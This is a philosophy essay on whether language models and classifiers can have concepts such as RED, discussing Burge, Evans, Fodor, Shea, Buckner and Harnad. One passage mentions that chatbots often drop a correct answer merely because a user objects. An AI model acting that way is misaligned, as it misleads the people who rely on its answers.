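Tyler Burge extended the point from words to thoughts in *Individualism and the Mental* (1979). A man who has had arthritis for years tells his doctor that it has spread to his thigh. The doctor explains that arthritis affects only the joints, and the man accepts this. It seems natural to say that he had a false belief about arthritis, which he could not have had without the concept ARTHRITIS. Burge then imagines the same man, with the same body and history, in a community that also uses "arthritis" for certain pains in the thigh.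 He makes no mistake there, and his belief is about a different condition. Nothing inside him differs between the two cases, so Burge concludes that the community helps to determine which concept he has.

Critics reply that the first man may have had a private concept covering both joints and thighs, and was wrong only about the word. His reaction counts somewhat against this, since he accepts that the doctor has corrected him about his illness. Burge also recognised that belonging to a community can make up for a thin grasp of a concept only if the person already has some grasp of it. For example, a woman who thinks "orangutan" is the name of a fruit drink does not believe that she has been drinking apes at breakfast.

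A person blind from birth can rely on sighted people for the concept RED, as Putnam relied on people who know trees for the word "elm". He meant to use the word as they did, and would have given way if a botanist had told him that his elm was a beech. A text-only model also learned the word partly from text written by people who can recognise elms, but that alone does not make it rely on them as Putnam did.

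Chatbots also often give way when challenged, and may abandon a correct answer merely because a user objects. Burge's patient accepts a correction from his doctor, but he would not accept an absurd one from a stranger. So a model that defers to a community must withdraw "red" when its reasons for using the word fail, and keep the word when someone merely insists that it is wrong. Even a model that did both might lose the correction when the conversation ended, because an ordinary conversation does not change its weights.

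In 1981 Putnam himself argued that a machine that only exchanged text would not refer to apples, because it would go on in the same way if apples ceased to exist. A model whose training has finished would indeed go on in the same way. This is less true of a series of models that engineers keep training on new text, since people would presumably write about the disappearance of apples, but those models would still rely on people to keep track of the apples.

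### What Wittgenstein's readers conclude about machines

According to Penco's *Wittgenstein, Contexts, and Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Wittgenstein at first considered it a category mistake to say that a machine thinks, like giving a colour to a number. He became less definite in the *Investigations*, where he remarks that people ascribe thinking only to human beings and to things that resemble them. He adds that the human body comes as close as possible to being a thinking machine.

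Hubert Dreyfus and Thomas Fuchs use "form of life" to exclude machines. Dreyfus held that nobody can program the human form of life. Fuchs argues that people interpret each other's words against a background of being born, growing, needing food and warmth, and dying, and that artificial systems cannot in principle share this background. On this view, people may use a chatbot's sentences about red in their own practice, but the chatbot takes no part in that practice. Penco cites Gerard Casey's objection that such arguments need the premise that machines could never be sufficiently like us, not just that they are unlike us now. That premise is hard to establish in advance.

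Sunday Grève (2023), in *Artificial Forms of Life*, argues that the premise is false. He imagines a history in which humanoid robots that digest, sleep and age have always lived among human beings, and for thousands of years nobody notices any difference. In that society, words such as "intelligent" would have developed to describe both groups. Our own psychological words also developed when people knew almost nothing about brains, so he concludes that finding wires in a friend's head would not show that she had never had a mind.

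If this is right, a machine could share the human form of life and presumably have RED as we do. But the standard is extremely high. Sunday Grève accepts that a superhuman robot would seem not to meet it, and he argues that no known animal shares any part of the human form of life. The thought experiment suggests that one very unusual machine could have RED, but it doesn't support the claim that a chatbot does.

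Penco is more favourable to existing systems. If understanding a language is mastering a technique, he finds it hard to deny that chatbots have mastered one, though their technique may differ from ours as an aeroplane's way of flying differs from a bird's. Margaret Masterman, one of the students to whom Wittgenstein dictated *The Blue Book*, went on to study the meanings of words through the contexts in which they occur, and Penco connects her work with later methods that extract patterns from text. But text is only one part of use in Wittgenstein's sense, which also includes actions such as the shopkeeper's opening a drawer and picking out apples.

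Penco accordingly warns against equating human and machine intelligence. People learn language from far less text, and they begin with perception, emotion and physical contact, while a model receives the products of a whole civilisation at the start. A network may also group things differently from us, in ways that even its programmers cannot understand. In the case of RED, a model could use "red" much as we do in ordinary sentences while grouping colours differently internally, and the disagreement might appear only in an unusual case, as the pupil's did after 1000.

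Stokhof (2025), in *On Travelling Concepts*, applies these ideas to understanding, which he treats as a "travelling" concept. Such a concept stays recognisable while its requirements change from one practice to another. A schoolchild and a mathematician can both understand calculus, although we expect different things of them. So he doesn't think there is a fixed yes-or-no answer to whether generative AI understands.

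He does think that chatbots without bodies do not understand language as people do, and that anyone who calls what they do "understanding language" is forking the concept, or splitting it in two. He argues that verbal tests stand in for other abilities. Someone who says that Amsterdam is in the Netherlands but cannot find either on a map does not know where Amsterdam is. Similarly, saying "Ripe tomatoes are red" is good evidence that a sighted child understands the sentence, because children who say it can usually pick out the red ones. A person blind from birth cannot pick them out by sight, but she buys tomatoes, asks for the red ones and complains if she gets green ones, so her words are still connected with things she does.

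Stokhof also requires accountability, by which he means being willing and able to justify what one says and to answer objections. He sees no reason in principle why a future system could not combine words with other actions, though it might perform them very differently. A system without a body can reserve a table with much the same result as when a person does it. Consoling a friend is harder to compare, since a person might do it with a silent embrace.

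He argues that whether AI systems become participants in our practices depends partly on whether we accept them. Our acceptance alone is not enough. A child may scold her doll for calling the grass red, but the doll still has no concept of red. Acceptance makes a difference only if the system also takes part in correcting others and being corrected.

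## The view that concepts must combine freely with one another

Gareth Evans's criterion for having a concept concerns how a person's thoughts relate to each other, rather than her dealings with other people. In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), he argued for the generality constraint: if someone can think that *a* is F, she must have the conceptual resources to think that *a* is G, for every property G of which she has a conception, and that *b* is F, for every object *b* she can think about.

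To "think" something here means to entertain it, whether or not one believes it. A person can think that the lime is red while wondering whether it is, denying it or imagining it. She also need not have had the thought before, as long as she is able to have it.

Evans argues for the constraint on the grounds that a thought is the exercise of separable abilities. To think that the tomato is red, a person needs an ability to think of the tomato and a grasp of what it is for something to be red. She uses the first ability again when she thinks that the tomato is round, and the second when she thinks that a brick is red. If she could think of the tomato only as red, even though she knew what being round was, we would have no reason to credit her with a separate ability to think of the tomato. She would have one indivisible state, even though we described it with a sentence of several words.

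### Nine thoughts

Pairing each of three objects (a tomato, a lime and a pebble) with each of three properties (red, round and heavy) gives nine thoughts. A hypothetical bird uses colour only to choose food, and shape and weight only to choose pebbles for its nest. The table shows which of the nine thoughts the bird and a human adult can have.

| | is red | is round | is heavy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
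| The tomato | bird, adult | adult | adult |
| The lime | bird, adult | adult | adult |
| The pebble | adult | bird, adult | bird, adult |

The photocell has none of the nine thoughts in the table. It gives the same signal for a red tomato and a red pebble, and nothing inside it stands for the tomato. We might credit it with "red here", but that is not one of the nine.

The bird can represent the tomato as red and the pebble as round, but not the tomato as round or the pebble as red, so it fails the constraint that concepts must combine freely. Its representations are bound to particular tasks, and people have some representations like this too. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of English speakers, who hear a sharp difference between the sounds /r/ and /l/. Someone can hear a sound as /r/ without having any representation of /r/ that she could use in deliberate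 thought. On this view, the category representation she uses to hear the sound is not a concept.

The adult fills all nine cells, including the false ones, using only six abilities. If she learns what it is to be poisonous, she gains three new thoughts at once, whereas the bird might have to acquire each one separately. With a hundred objects and a hundred properties, two hundred abilities would yield ten thousand thoughts.

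However, Evans's reason better supports requiring some recombination than requiring unlimited recombination. If someone can think of the tomato as red, round and soft, her ability to think of the tomato is already separate from her grasp of redness. It would remain separate even if she could not think of the tomato as having some other property. Evans treated the constraint as an ideal that actual thinking only approximates. Imogen Dickie, in *The Generality of Particular Thought* (2010), objects to two arguments for his strong version and defends a weaker one, on which a thinker must be able to combine each concept with a reasonable range of others.

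### Absurd thoughts and absent things

Evans made an exception for properties of the wrong category. Someone who can think about Julius Caesar and about prime numbers need not be able to think that Caesar is a prime number, or that the number seven is red. Camp (2004) argues against this exception in *The generality constraint, nonsense, and categorial restrictions*. Sentences like these often have inferential roles. For example, if seven is red, then it is coloured and it isn't green. Listeners rely on such inferences to interpret metaphors such as "Life's but a walking shadow". Camp sees no good reason to deny truth conditions to a sentence that has an inferential role, so "Caesar is a prime number" may simply be false.

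Camp's opponents think that a sentence like "Seven is red" expresses nothing that could be true or false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Category Mistakes* describes syntactic, semantic and pragmatic explanations of what is wrong with such sentences. A pragmatic explanation suits Camp, because it allows that the thought exists even if there is no point in expressing it. Her position also fits the fact that we seem to need to understand "Seven is red" to see why it is absurd. But the dispute hardly affects the imagined bird, because the thought it cannot think, that the pebble is red, is not absurd.

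Recombination alone may also be too easy a test for having concepts. A sorting machine with one sensor for colour and another for shape could signal all four combinations of red or green with round or square. But it would signal "red, round" only when something red and round was in front of it, and could not use that combination to plan or wonder.

In *Putting Thoughts to Work* (2009), Camp adds a condition that excludes such a machine. She holds that a creature has concepts if and only if it can entertain many of the thoughts that result from recombining its representational abilities, and can do so when the things those thoughts represent are not in front of it. An animal that picks up a stick on its way to a termite nest it cannot yet see gives some evidence of this. Camp offers the condition as a compromise between cognitive scientists who think recombination is enough and philosophers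 who think concepts require language. It is more lenient than Evans's condition in requiring many recombinations rather than every one, but it also rules out some systems that would meet his.

### Whether bees pass

Carruthers (2004), in *On Being Simple Minded*, argues that ants and bees have minds, and that bees have beliefs and desires. He relies on studies of how bees navigate. A forager that has found food returns to the hive and performs a dance whose angle indicates the food's direction relative to the sun and whose duration indicates its distance. Other bees then fly to the food.

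In 1986 the biologist James Gould reported catching bees as they left the hive for a familiar feeding site and carrying them somewhere else in the dark. When he released them, they flew straight towards the feeding site, along a route they had not used before. In another experiment, foragers danced for food on a boat in the middle of a lake, and the bees in the hive ignored them. More bees flew out as the boat neared the far shore, so they were not just reluctant to fly over water. One interpretation is that the bees in the hive had compared the dance with what they knew of the area and found it implausible.

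Carruthers takes such behaviour to involve structured states. A bee represents food as lying in a certain direction at a certain distance from the hive, and uses this together with its desire for food and its own position to choose where to fly. It can represent many combinations of direction and distance, and scouts use the same dance for possible nest sites. (Bees see red poorly if at all, so the colour in a bee's table would have to be something like blue, which Karl von Frisch trained them to associate with sugar.)

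Other researchers have questioned both experiments. Gould's bees may have recognised landmarks visible from where he released them. Wray and colleagues repeated the lake experiment in 2008 and found that bees did not reject dances for food on the water. There is independent evidence for structured spatial memory, though. Menzel and colleagues tracked displaced bees by radar in 2005 and found that they could fly directly home from unexpected places, sometimes by way of a feeder, which suggests a map-like memory.

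Even so, bees probably could not combine everything they represent with everything else. In *Invertebrate Minds* (2007), Carruthers denies that having concepts requires meeting the strict version of the constraint. In a 2009 chapter, *Invertebrate concepts confront the generality constraint (and win)*, he distinguishes several versions, dismisses some as ill-motivated and argues that the others support the claim that invertebrates have concepts. The weak version he accepts requires, roughly, that each concept in a thought could also occur with other concepts in some other thoughts. If the imagined bird also used smell to choose food, its representations of tomatoes, limes and redness would meet this requirement, though it still could not think that the pebble is red.

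Aguilera Dreyse (2011), in *Do honeybees have concepts?*, replies that honeybees do not satisfy the generality constraint, and that they also fail an individuation condition, which concerns what makes a representation one concept rather than another. For example, a bee's state might represent nectar, anything sweet or just a place worth visiting, and its flights may be compatible with all three. Carruthers's weak version fits Evans's reason for the constraint, since even limited recombination is evidence of separate abilities. But it does not require the flexibility that made the constraint seem distinctive of thought. Bees can represent very many locations, yet nearly all the combinations in the navigation studies pair a goal with a place.

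Limited recombination also occurs in the minds of more complex animals. Many animals represent quantities approximately, and can tell two quantities apart only if the ratio between them is large enough. Such an animal might represent 8 things as fewer than 16 and 9 things as fewer than 18, but be unable to represent 8 as fewer than 9. Beck (2012), in *The Generality Constraint and the Structure of Thought*, argues that these states violate the constraint and so have nonconceptual content, even though they are cognitive and not merely perceptual. He concludes that whether a mental state has nonconceptual content is largely an empirical question.

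### A label that opens onto a store

Evans's constraint does not explain how a new combination of concepts can be useful to someone who has never come across anything like it. In *Concepts at the Interface*, Shea (2024) asks the reader to imagine a skiing crab in a graduation gown. Readers have no memory of such a thing, but they can still picture it and work out what the crab is doing with its claws. The concepts of crabs and skiing each supply images, assumptions and beliefs, and combining them produces a situation the reader can explore.

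Shea is interested in deliberation, thinking that goes beyond reacting to what is in front of us. Someone deciding whether to paint her kitchen red may reason that her lease forbids dark walls, that this red is dark, and that she therefore needs permission. She may also picture the walls in the evening, feel uneasy at the picture, and remember how hard it was to paint over the last dark colour. On Shea's view, she uses the same concept RED in the reasoning and in the imagining.

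It can play both roles because it is a label in working memory, the limited store for what a person is currently thinking about. The label combines with others into sentence-like thoughts, and it gives access to what Shea calls informational models, which include visual and motor systems, maps of space, learned values and stored facts. Thinking KITCHEN and RED together can make these systems run offline, which he calls simulation. The label is therefore distinct from the information it gives access to, and only the label is the concept.

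Shea contrasts the sentence-like way of combining representations with the way a map combines them. Heemskerk and Piccinini, in *Predication as Structural Representation*, illustrate the difference with contour lines. Closely spaced lines represent steep ground, so their spacing cannot also represent its colour. An internal colour space has a similar limit. If distance in it represents how different two colours look, it can place scarlet near crimson but cannot represent that the lease forbids scarlet. Subject and predicate can combine with far fewer restrictions, so RED can combine with KITCHEN, LEASE or ARGUMENT.

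Heemskerk and Piccinini doubt that this is a difference in kind. They argue that joining a subject to a predicate also mirrors structure, since it corresponds to the relation between an object and its property, and is just less restricted than other ways of doing so. They point out that almost anything can be above something else, while size and density prevent many things from being inside others, so ABOVE already combines more freely than INSIDE. They suggest that concepts compress sensory information into something close to a word, and expand it again when a person imagines what the word describes. If they are right, freedom of combination comes in degrees, and the imagined bird, the bee and the adult may differ in how much freedom they have.

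### Fisher and Shea on language models

If concepts must also connect to sensory and motor information, combining words well is not enough to have them. Fisher draws this conclusion about large language models in *Distinctively Human*, using Shea's description of concepts as "plug and play" devices and the example of LAVENDER. Someone deciding whether to plant lavender by her door can imagine how it would look and the sound of bees as she leaves the house. A language model can list the advantages and disadvantages of planting it, but Fisher argues that it cannot simulate seeing, smelling or picking lavender because it has never done so. She adds that models seem to have no long-term memory for recalling facts about lavender, and only generate a probable continuation of each prompt. She therefore thinks they fail the "plug-and-playability" test, but leaves open whether they combine words in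 the way that abstract reasoning requires.

The point about memory is doubtful. A model's weights persist from one prompt to the next, and in 2022 Meng, Bau and colleagues changed individual facts a model had learned, such as which city the Eiffel Tower is in, by editing a small part of its weights. Some part of the weights was therefore storing those facts. The argument from the senses is stronger for text-only models than for multimodal ones, some of which control robots.

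Shea, in *Symposium on Concepts at the Interface*, agrees that current language models lack many of the special-purpose systems that people use for simulation, but he is less sure that they lack all of them. If a model can learn from text how similar the colours are to one another, as Søgaard has argued, it may have a special-purpose representation of colour in which it could run simulations. Even a colour space that matched human perception only weakly, as in Loyola and colleagues' models, might be usable. It is harder to establish whether the model uses that space offline. Asked how a red kitchen would look at dusk, a model that could simulate with its colour space might move from the position for red towards the darker colours and base its answer on the position it reached, but a model that merely repeated what people write about dusk might give the same answer.

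Shea also denies that his theory commits him to Fisher's conclusion, because some definitions of "concept" don't require plug-and-play. The difference he cares about would remain under any definition. Human deliberation combines visual, motor, emotional and factual information in one representation of a situation, which he calls a global playground. He thinks future systems may soon be able to do the same, but also that this may be far beyond them.

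### Which information belongs to RED

Fisher's test assumes that we can tell which stores of information a concept gives access to. In a review of Shea's book, Machery (2026) doubts that the book's theory explains this. Thinking of cats may call up a visual image on one occasion and a list of typical features on another, so the link between the concept and its stores must be a disposition to activate any of them. But thinking of cats can also make Machery think about poetry. If that disposition counts too, the label CAT gives access to nearly everything he knows, and it is misleading to call it a label for particular stores.

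Shea might answer that only information about cats counts. Machery objects that "about" is no clearer, because anything could be relevant to thinking about cats, and it is hard to say what would make a motor program *about* them. For RED, it is unclear whether the unease of the woman choosing paint is part of her concept or just an effect of thinking about a red kitchen. Shea could perhaps appeal to how the woman learned the link or how reliably she uses it in planning, but the boundary between the concept and its effects would remain vague.

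Shea also uses this link to explain why RED on Monday and RED on Friday are one concept. The label in working memory may take a different physical form on the two days, but it is connected to the same persisting body of information. Machery finds this hard to reconcile with Shea's view that some reasoning is formal. A formal inference depends on the shape of its symbols, not on what they are connected to, as when a computer matches two identical strings. Shea suggested to him that the label keeps the same physical form within one episode of reasoning but not between episodes. Machery asks why the form should not also stay the same between episodes if it can do so within one.

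Machery is also unconvinced by Shea's account of the frame problem, which is how a thinker finds the relevant facts without searching through everything she knows. Shea argues that learned systems have many judgements of relevance built into them, somewhat as a trained neural network does, and that concepts let a person use these systems for new purposes. For example, a person thinking about a red kitchen thinks of the evening light without searching all her memories of red. Machery replies that similar things may not be relevant ones. Crimson is similar to scarlet, but the relevant fact about the kitchen may be a clause in the lease. Concepts can change which things count as similar for a given purpose, but the thinker must still work out which changes to make, and that may be the frame problem again.

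### Combination without speech or a body

The generality constraint applies to the concepts that a single thinker has. A thinker with only six concepts could satisfy it, and two thinkers could satisfy it without sharing any concepts, so it doesn't require a public language. The castaway who sorts berries by his painted samples could satisfy it by wondering whether tomorrow's berries will be red. The constraint doesn't require a body either, because nothing in the table depends on how the thinker acquired RED or what she can do with her hands. A person blind from birth, for example, can fill in the whole column for red.

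In Shea's account, the senses matter more as a source of the information that makes human concepts powerful than as a condition on combining them. A system with a camera and no limbs could have some of that information but not the rest. A text-only model can write all nine sentences about the tomato, the lime and the pebble, but that does not show that it combines separate internal states for the lime and for redness when it writes "The lime is red".

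## The view that one reliable representation can be a concept

Jerry Fodor agreed that people reason with RED, share it and combine it with other concepts, but he denied that its links to particular other concepts make it the concept RED. In *Concepts: Where Cognitive Science Went Wrong* (1998) he defended conceptual atomism, the view that having one concept does not require having any other particular concept, and remarked that almost nobody else in his field agreed with him. Block's *Holism, Mental and Semantic* contrasts atomism, on which no part of a thinker's web of beliefs fixes what a belief is about, with holism and with molecularism, on which only a small part does. A molecularist might say, for example, that "chase" means "try to catch".

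Fodor holds that the mental symbol RED gets its content from a law of nature by which red things cause the symbol to occur. According to Horsey (2006), in *The Content and Acquisition of Lexical Concepts*, Fodor's position combines two separate claims, that content consists entirely in lawful relations between mind and world, and that the concepts people express with single words have no internal structure.

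### One property and many routes to it

Atomism easily explains how the shopper, the gardener and the physicist can disagree about whether a curtain is red. Each has a symbol that red things cause, so they share a concept even though their beliefs differ. When the shopper learns about wavelengths, she gains a belief without changing her concept.

It also doesn't matter how red things cause the symbol. As *Atomism, Pluralism, and Conceptual Content* explains, atomists think that content depends on the causal relation itself, not on what mediates it, even if other concepts do. The shopper looks at the curtain, the physicist may use a spectrometer, and a person blind from birth asks someone. The physicist needs a lot of theory to read her instrument, but the others manage without it, so the theory is not part of RED. This is less obvious for DEMOCRACY, because perhaps only a creature that can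 reason could respond reliably to democracies. An atomist can accept that, as long as no particular set of other concepts is necessary.

Two concepts can also stand for the same property. Someone reading about coats of arms may use the word "gules" before she learns that it is the heraldic term for red. An atomist would say that she has two mental symbols with the same reference but different forms, much as two words can differ in spelling.

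Another argument for atomism concerns how concepts combine. Fodor and Lepore, in *Why Compositionality Won't Go Away*, call compositionality, the idea that complex concepts get their meanings from the simpler concepts in them, the "sovereign test" for theories of word meaning. Suppose someone believes that red mushrooms are dangerous, but not that red things or mushrooms in general are. Her inference from RED MUSHROOM to DANGEROUS does not come from the inferential roles of RED and MUSHROOM. If all her inferences fix meaning, the meaning of RED MUSHROOM does not come from its parts. On an atomist view it does, because RED MUSHROOM applies to whatever both RED and MUSHROOM apply to. An inferentialist can reply that the inference about danger does not help fix the meaning, but that raises Quine's problem again.

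### A detector that makes mistakes

The most serious problem for atomism is explaining error without appealing to other concepts. Suppose a detector comes across 1,000 red things and 1,000 orange things, with 50 of the orange ones under a dim lamp.

| What the detector meets | Number | Responses | If the state means RED | If it means RED-OR-DIM-ORANGE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red things | 1,000 | 950 | 950 correct | 950 correct |
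| Orange things under a dim lamp | 50 | 50 | 50 mistaken | 50 correct |
| Orange things in good light | 950 | 0 | no response | no response |

If the detector's state means whatever causes it, all 1,000 responses are correct, just as Davidson's sorting machine made no mistake by its own rule. We then can't say, as we would like to, that the state means RED and that 50 of the responses are mistakes. Fodor called this the disjunction problem.

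The most frequent cause cannot determine the content, because in a dim warehouse full of oranges the detector would mostly respond to oranges. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* describes a better proposal by Robert Rupert, which compares how efficiently different kinds of thing cause the state. Red things cause it 95% of the time and orange things only 5% of the time, so the state represents red things. However, orange things under a dim lamp cause it 100% of the time. Rupert can exclude them because he considers only natural kinds, such as dogs, and "orange thing under a dim lamp" is not a natural kind. But it is doubtful whether "red thing" is one either, so his theory may not apply to RED.

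We might instead count only what causes the state in good light. Fodor objected that the state could then just as well mean RED-IN-GOOD-LIGHT. Even if the state means RED when the light is good, we would still need a reason to think it means RED in the dark.

### Fodor's answer

Fodor's own solution, asymmetric dependence, is based on what would happen if one of the two causal links were absent. Dim orange things cause the state only because they look like red things, but red things would cause it even if dim orange things did not.

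| Link we remove | Do red things still cause the state? | Do dim orange things still cause it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From red things to the state | no | no |
| From dim orange things to the state | yes | no |

The second link depends on the first, but the first does not depend on the second. More exactly, a state X means red if:

1. it is a law that red things cause X;
2. anything else that causes X does so only because red things do, and not the other way round;
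3. this dependence holds at the time, and is not just a fact about how the links arose.

The third condition excludes cases like Pavlov's dog. A bell made the dog salivate only because food had done so first, but salivation does not mean food.

The main difficulty is that the same test can pick out the wrong cause. Suppose that red things cause X only by sending a pattern of light, P, to the eye. If we changed their surfaces so that they no longer sent P, P would still cause X but red things would not. If we removed the link from P to X, red things would stop causing X too. The link from red things therefore depends on the link from P, and the test implies that X means P rather than red. The Stanford Encyclopedia considers it unrealistic to suppose that dogs affect us through a single pattern, since we can also hear them. Different appearances and sounds sustain the link to dogs separately,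 and there may be no basic link on which all the others depend. Colour is closer to the single-pattern case, because only sight detects it directly.

It is also unclear why the dependence should hold. An electrode could produce the same brain state whether or not red things did. The natural explanation of the orange case is that people *take* dim orange things to be red, but this assumes the content that Fodor wants to explain. And if nothing outside the mind is coloured, as some philosophers believe, no law links red things with RED.

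### What the detector is for

Fred Dretske's first solution, from 1981, was that training fixes the content. A teacher trains the learner to respond to red things in good conditions, and once training ends, a response to anything else is a mistake. Fodor objected that learning has no definite end, which is true of children but not of an image classifier, because engineers stop adjusting its weights at a definite time. He also objected that a dim orange thing would have caused the same response if it had appeared in the last lesson, so the learner may have learned RED-OR-DIM-ORANGE. We cannot reply that the teacher meant red, because the theory was supposed to explain meaning without relying on anyone's intentions. This second objection is weaker against a classifier whose training pictures included dim orange things labelled "orange", since training would then have penalised the response,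 though no set of pictures covers every possible case.

In later work, Dretske held that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. Since a thing can fail to perform its function, this allows for error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) explains why he was not satisfied with this simple version. Some ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that guide them down to oxygen-free mud, which they need to survive. A bar magnet can draw them upwards and kill them. If the magnets' function is to indicate oxygen-free mud, they have misrepresented where it is, but if their function is to indicate the direction of the magnetic field, they have worked correctly. Dretske responded by requiring that a creature be able to learn new ways of detecting the same thing, so that its state could not stand for any fixed list of signs. Critics dispute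 whether this requirement solves the problem, and it seems to exclude innate perception.

Ruth Millikan looks instead at how a system uses a representation. Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, illustrates her approach with monkeys' alarm calls. A call means the circumstance in which the listeners' response helps them survive. The same can apply inside one animal. Suppose a monkey's visual system produces a state that makes it eat berries, and its ancestors survived because the berries that triggered the state were usually red and ripe. Orange berries at dusk also triggered it, but eating them did the ancestors no good, so the response to orange berries is a mistake. But the red berries fed the ancestors because they were ripe, so the state might mean RIPE instead of RED.

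Paul Pietroski illustrated this difficulty with imaginary creatures called kimu. They are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that red things cause. These kimu enjoy the state, so they climb a hill every morning to see the red sunrise. Predators called snorf hunt in the valley at dawn, so the kimu with the mutation survive. On Millikan's theory, their state means that there are no snorf nearby, and nothing in them represents red. But they would eagerly walk over to a red flag placed among snorf. Millikan accepts the result. Carolyn Price defends it by arguing that avoiding predators is a better reason for climbing a hill than wanting to see red. The flag still seems to me a strong objection, because the kimu follow red even when it leads them to the snorf.

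Karen Neander's theory gives a more natural answer. If natural selection favoured a visual system for producing a state in response to red, that state means red, and it misrepresents when a dim orange thing causes it. So the kimu do represent red. But Neander's theory covers only perceptual representations, and it does not explain how a thought about tomorrow could get its content, since tomorrow has never caused anything.

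The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that no solution to the disjunction problem is generally accepted. *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, a post on a philosophy of mind blog, describes a conversation in which three philosophers connected with Rutgers, Fodor's university, thought the whole project of psychosemantics had failed, and the blogger replied that it had made important progress. The lack of a solution does not refute atomism, because a successful theory might make no mention of other concepts. But atomists cannot yet explain why the detector's state means RED.

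### A mind with one belief

If RED gets its content from red things alone, a creature could perhaps believe that something is red and have no other beliefs. Fodor and Lepore discussed such "punctate" minds in *Holism: A Shopper's Guide* (1992).

There are good reasons to doubt that a punctate mind is possible. Beliefs normally work together with desires and other beliefs to guide what a creature does, and it is hard to see what would make an isolated state a belief. Even a creature whose only belief was that something is red would probably have more than one concept, because it would need a way to think of the thing as well as the concept RED.

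But it would not follow that RED requires any particular other concept. Let H(*m*, *c*) mean that mind *m* has concept *c*, where *m* ranges over all possible minds. The claim that RED always needs company is:

∀*m* [H(*m*, RED) → ∃*c* (*c* ≠ RED ∧ H(*m*, *c*))]

An inferentialist who thinks that RED requires COLOURED needs a stronger claim:

∃*c* [*c* ≠ RED ∧ ∀*m* (H(*m*, RED) → H(*m*, *c*))]

The first claim is that every mind with RED has some other concept, and the second is that there is one other concept they all have. The first could be true and the second false if, for example, one mind had only RED and ROUND and another had only RED and HEAVY. Atomists about concepts deny only the second claim, so their view could be true even if punctate minds were impossible. If punctate minds are possible, however, holism is false.

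It is hard to settle whether a single isolated representation can be a concept without already relying on a theory of content. Bilgrami (1998) argues that Fodor and Lepore's criticism of holism presupposes Fodor's own theory at a crucial point, although they deny it. He challenges Fodor to show how well he can do without holism, and suggests that any trouble he has would be something like an argument for holism.

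### Whether an atomist would credit a classifier

Atomism can seem to imply that any reliable detector has a concept. Castellano (2018), in *Concepts: Neither Representations nor Abilities but Rules*, imagines a cat trained to hold up a sign saying "dog" when and only when she comes across a dog. He argues that, on theories like Fodor's, the cat represents each dog as a dog, although all we know is that dogs reliably make her hold up the sign.

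Fodor can reply that this is not enough for a concept. In his 1998 book, he says that having the concept of something is being able to think about it "as such", and he denies that this consists in being able to recognise it. A machine could sort red balls from white ones by weight, if the red ones happened to be heavier, without representing red at all. To be a concept, a state that does represent red must also be able to occur in thoughts.

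*Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* (Lovering and Pavlick, 2022) lists five conditions from Fodor's book and turns some of his criteria into tests for networks. Concepts are particular things in the mind that act as causes and effects, they apply to things in the world, they are constituents of thoughts and of one another, many of them are learned, and different people can share them. Suppose an image classifier has an internal state that responds to red things in pictures and causes the output "red". That state could meet every condition but the third, if we assume that someone can solve the disjunction problem. The network learned the state, and another network could have one of the same type.

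This simple classifier does not meet the condition about thoughts, because nothing in it stands for the tomato in a way that can combine with its state for red. It therefore cannot think that the tomato is red. Lovering and Pavlick also read Fodor as allowing that a thinker can use a concept when the thing it represents is absent, much as Camp requires. In normal use, the classifier's state for red becomes active only when the classifier receives a suitable picture.

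So even Fodor would probably deny that a lone classifier has the concept RED, though he could allow that it has a state that means red. On his view, a system with RED needs enough other concepts to form thoughts, but no particular ones, such as GREEN or COLOURED. This is combinatorial integration, and it puts Fodor closer to Evans than to someone who thinks a detector is enough. To credit the classifier with a concept, we would have to drop the condition about thoughts and use "concept" for any category representation with content. Brandom was willing to let people use the word that way.

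### Abstraction in deep networks

A state that represents red in general must leave out the differences between red things. John Locke proposed in the seventeenth century that people form general ideas by abstraction. For example, someone notices the same colour in milk, chalk and snow, ignores their other features, and uses the colour to represent all white things. Locke did not explain how the mind does this. George Berkeley objected that a general idea of a triangle would have to be of a triangle with no particular shape, and a general idea of red would have to be of a red that was neither scarlet nor crimson.

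Cameron Buckner argues in *Empiricism without Magic* (2018) that deep convolutional networks, a common type of image classifier, perform this kind of abstraction. A convolutional layer applies the same small detector at every position in a picture. A pooling unit then outputs the highest value from a group of neighbouring positions. For example, if a detector for red gives 0.1, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.0 at four positions in a picture of a tomato, the pooling unit outputs 0.9. If the tomato moves slightly and the values become 0.0, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.2, the unit still outputs 0.9, so its output indicates the colour without its exact position.

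Over many layers, such steps make the network less sensitive to differences in position, size and angle that don't matter for the category. Buckner calls this transformational abstraction. The general representation is a region of the network's internal space. This region can include both scarlet and crimson things, so the representation need not be an image of some impossible shade in between.

Edmund Husserl had raised another objection to the empiricists. A red square is like a red triangle in colour and like a green square in shape, so to group things by similarity we must already have picked out the respect in which they are similar. A classifier's labels pick out that respect for it. If the red square and the red triangle both have the label "red", training pushes the network to treat them alike, and it needs no earlier concept of colour. But people chose the labels, so this does not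 explain how people came to group things by colour.

Two networks trained on different pictures may also end up with different boundaries for the red region. If similarity determined what the networks represent, they would represent slightly different categories. An atomist could say that both represent red, as long as the right lawful link connects each to red things.

Buckner's argument is about how a system could form general category representations from experience, and he does not claim that having one is enough for thought. In *From Deep Learning to Rational Machines* (2023), he argues that more humanlike systems would also need parts that serve as memory, imagination and attention. An atomist could accept his account of how a network becomes sensitive to red and still deny that the network has the concept RED until it can use the representation in a thought, such as the thought that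 the tomato is red.

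## The view that concepts need a body, and the replies to it

On Fodor's theory, the symbol RED gets its content from the red things that cause it to occur. Red things have affected a text-only model only through what people wrote about them, so it is natural to suspect that the model's word "red" has no content. Many people who suspect this say that concepts need a body. They have at least four separate reasons, each with its own requirement, and a robot that meets one requirement may fail another.

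### A dictionary that only leads to more words

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), Stevan Harnad imagines someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese. She looks up the character for red and finds other characters, then looks those up and finds more. If she already spoke English, she might work out the meanings by guessing which characters stand for things she knows. But if Chinese were her first language, she would have no way to start learning what the characters mean.

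Harnad thought that the AI programs of his day, which manipulated symbols by explicit rules, were in this position. He proposed connecting some symbols to two kinds of sensory representation. An iconic representation preserves the pattern that a thing projects onto the senses, and a categorical representation keeps only the features that members of a category share. On his account, only some concepts need direct contact with their objects, because a learner who can sort horses and stripes in this way can name them, and can then learn to recognise a zebra from the description "a horse with stripes".

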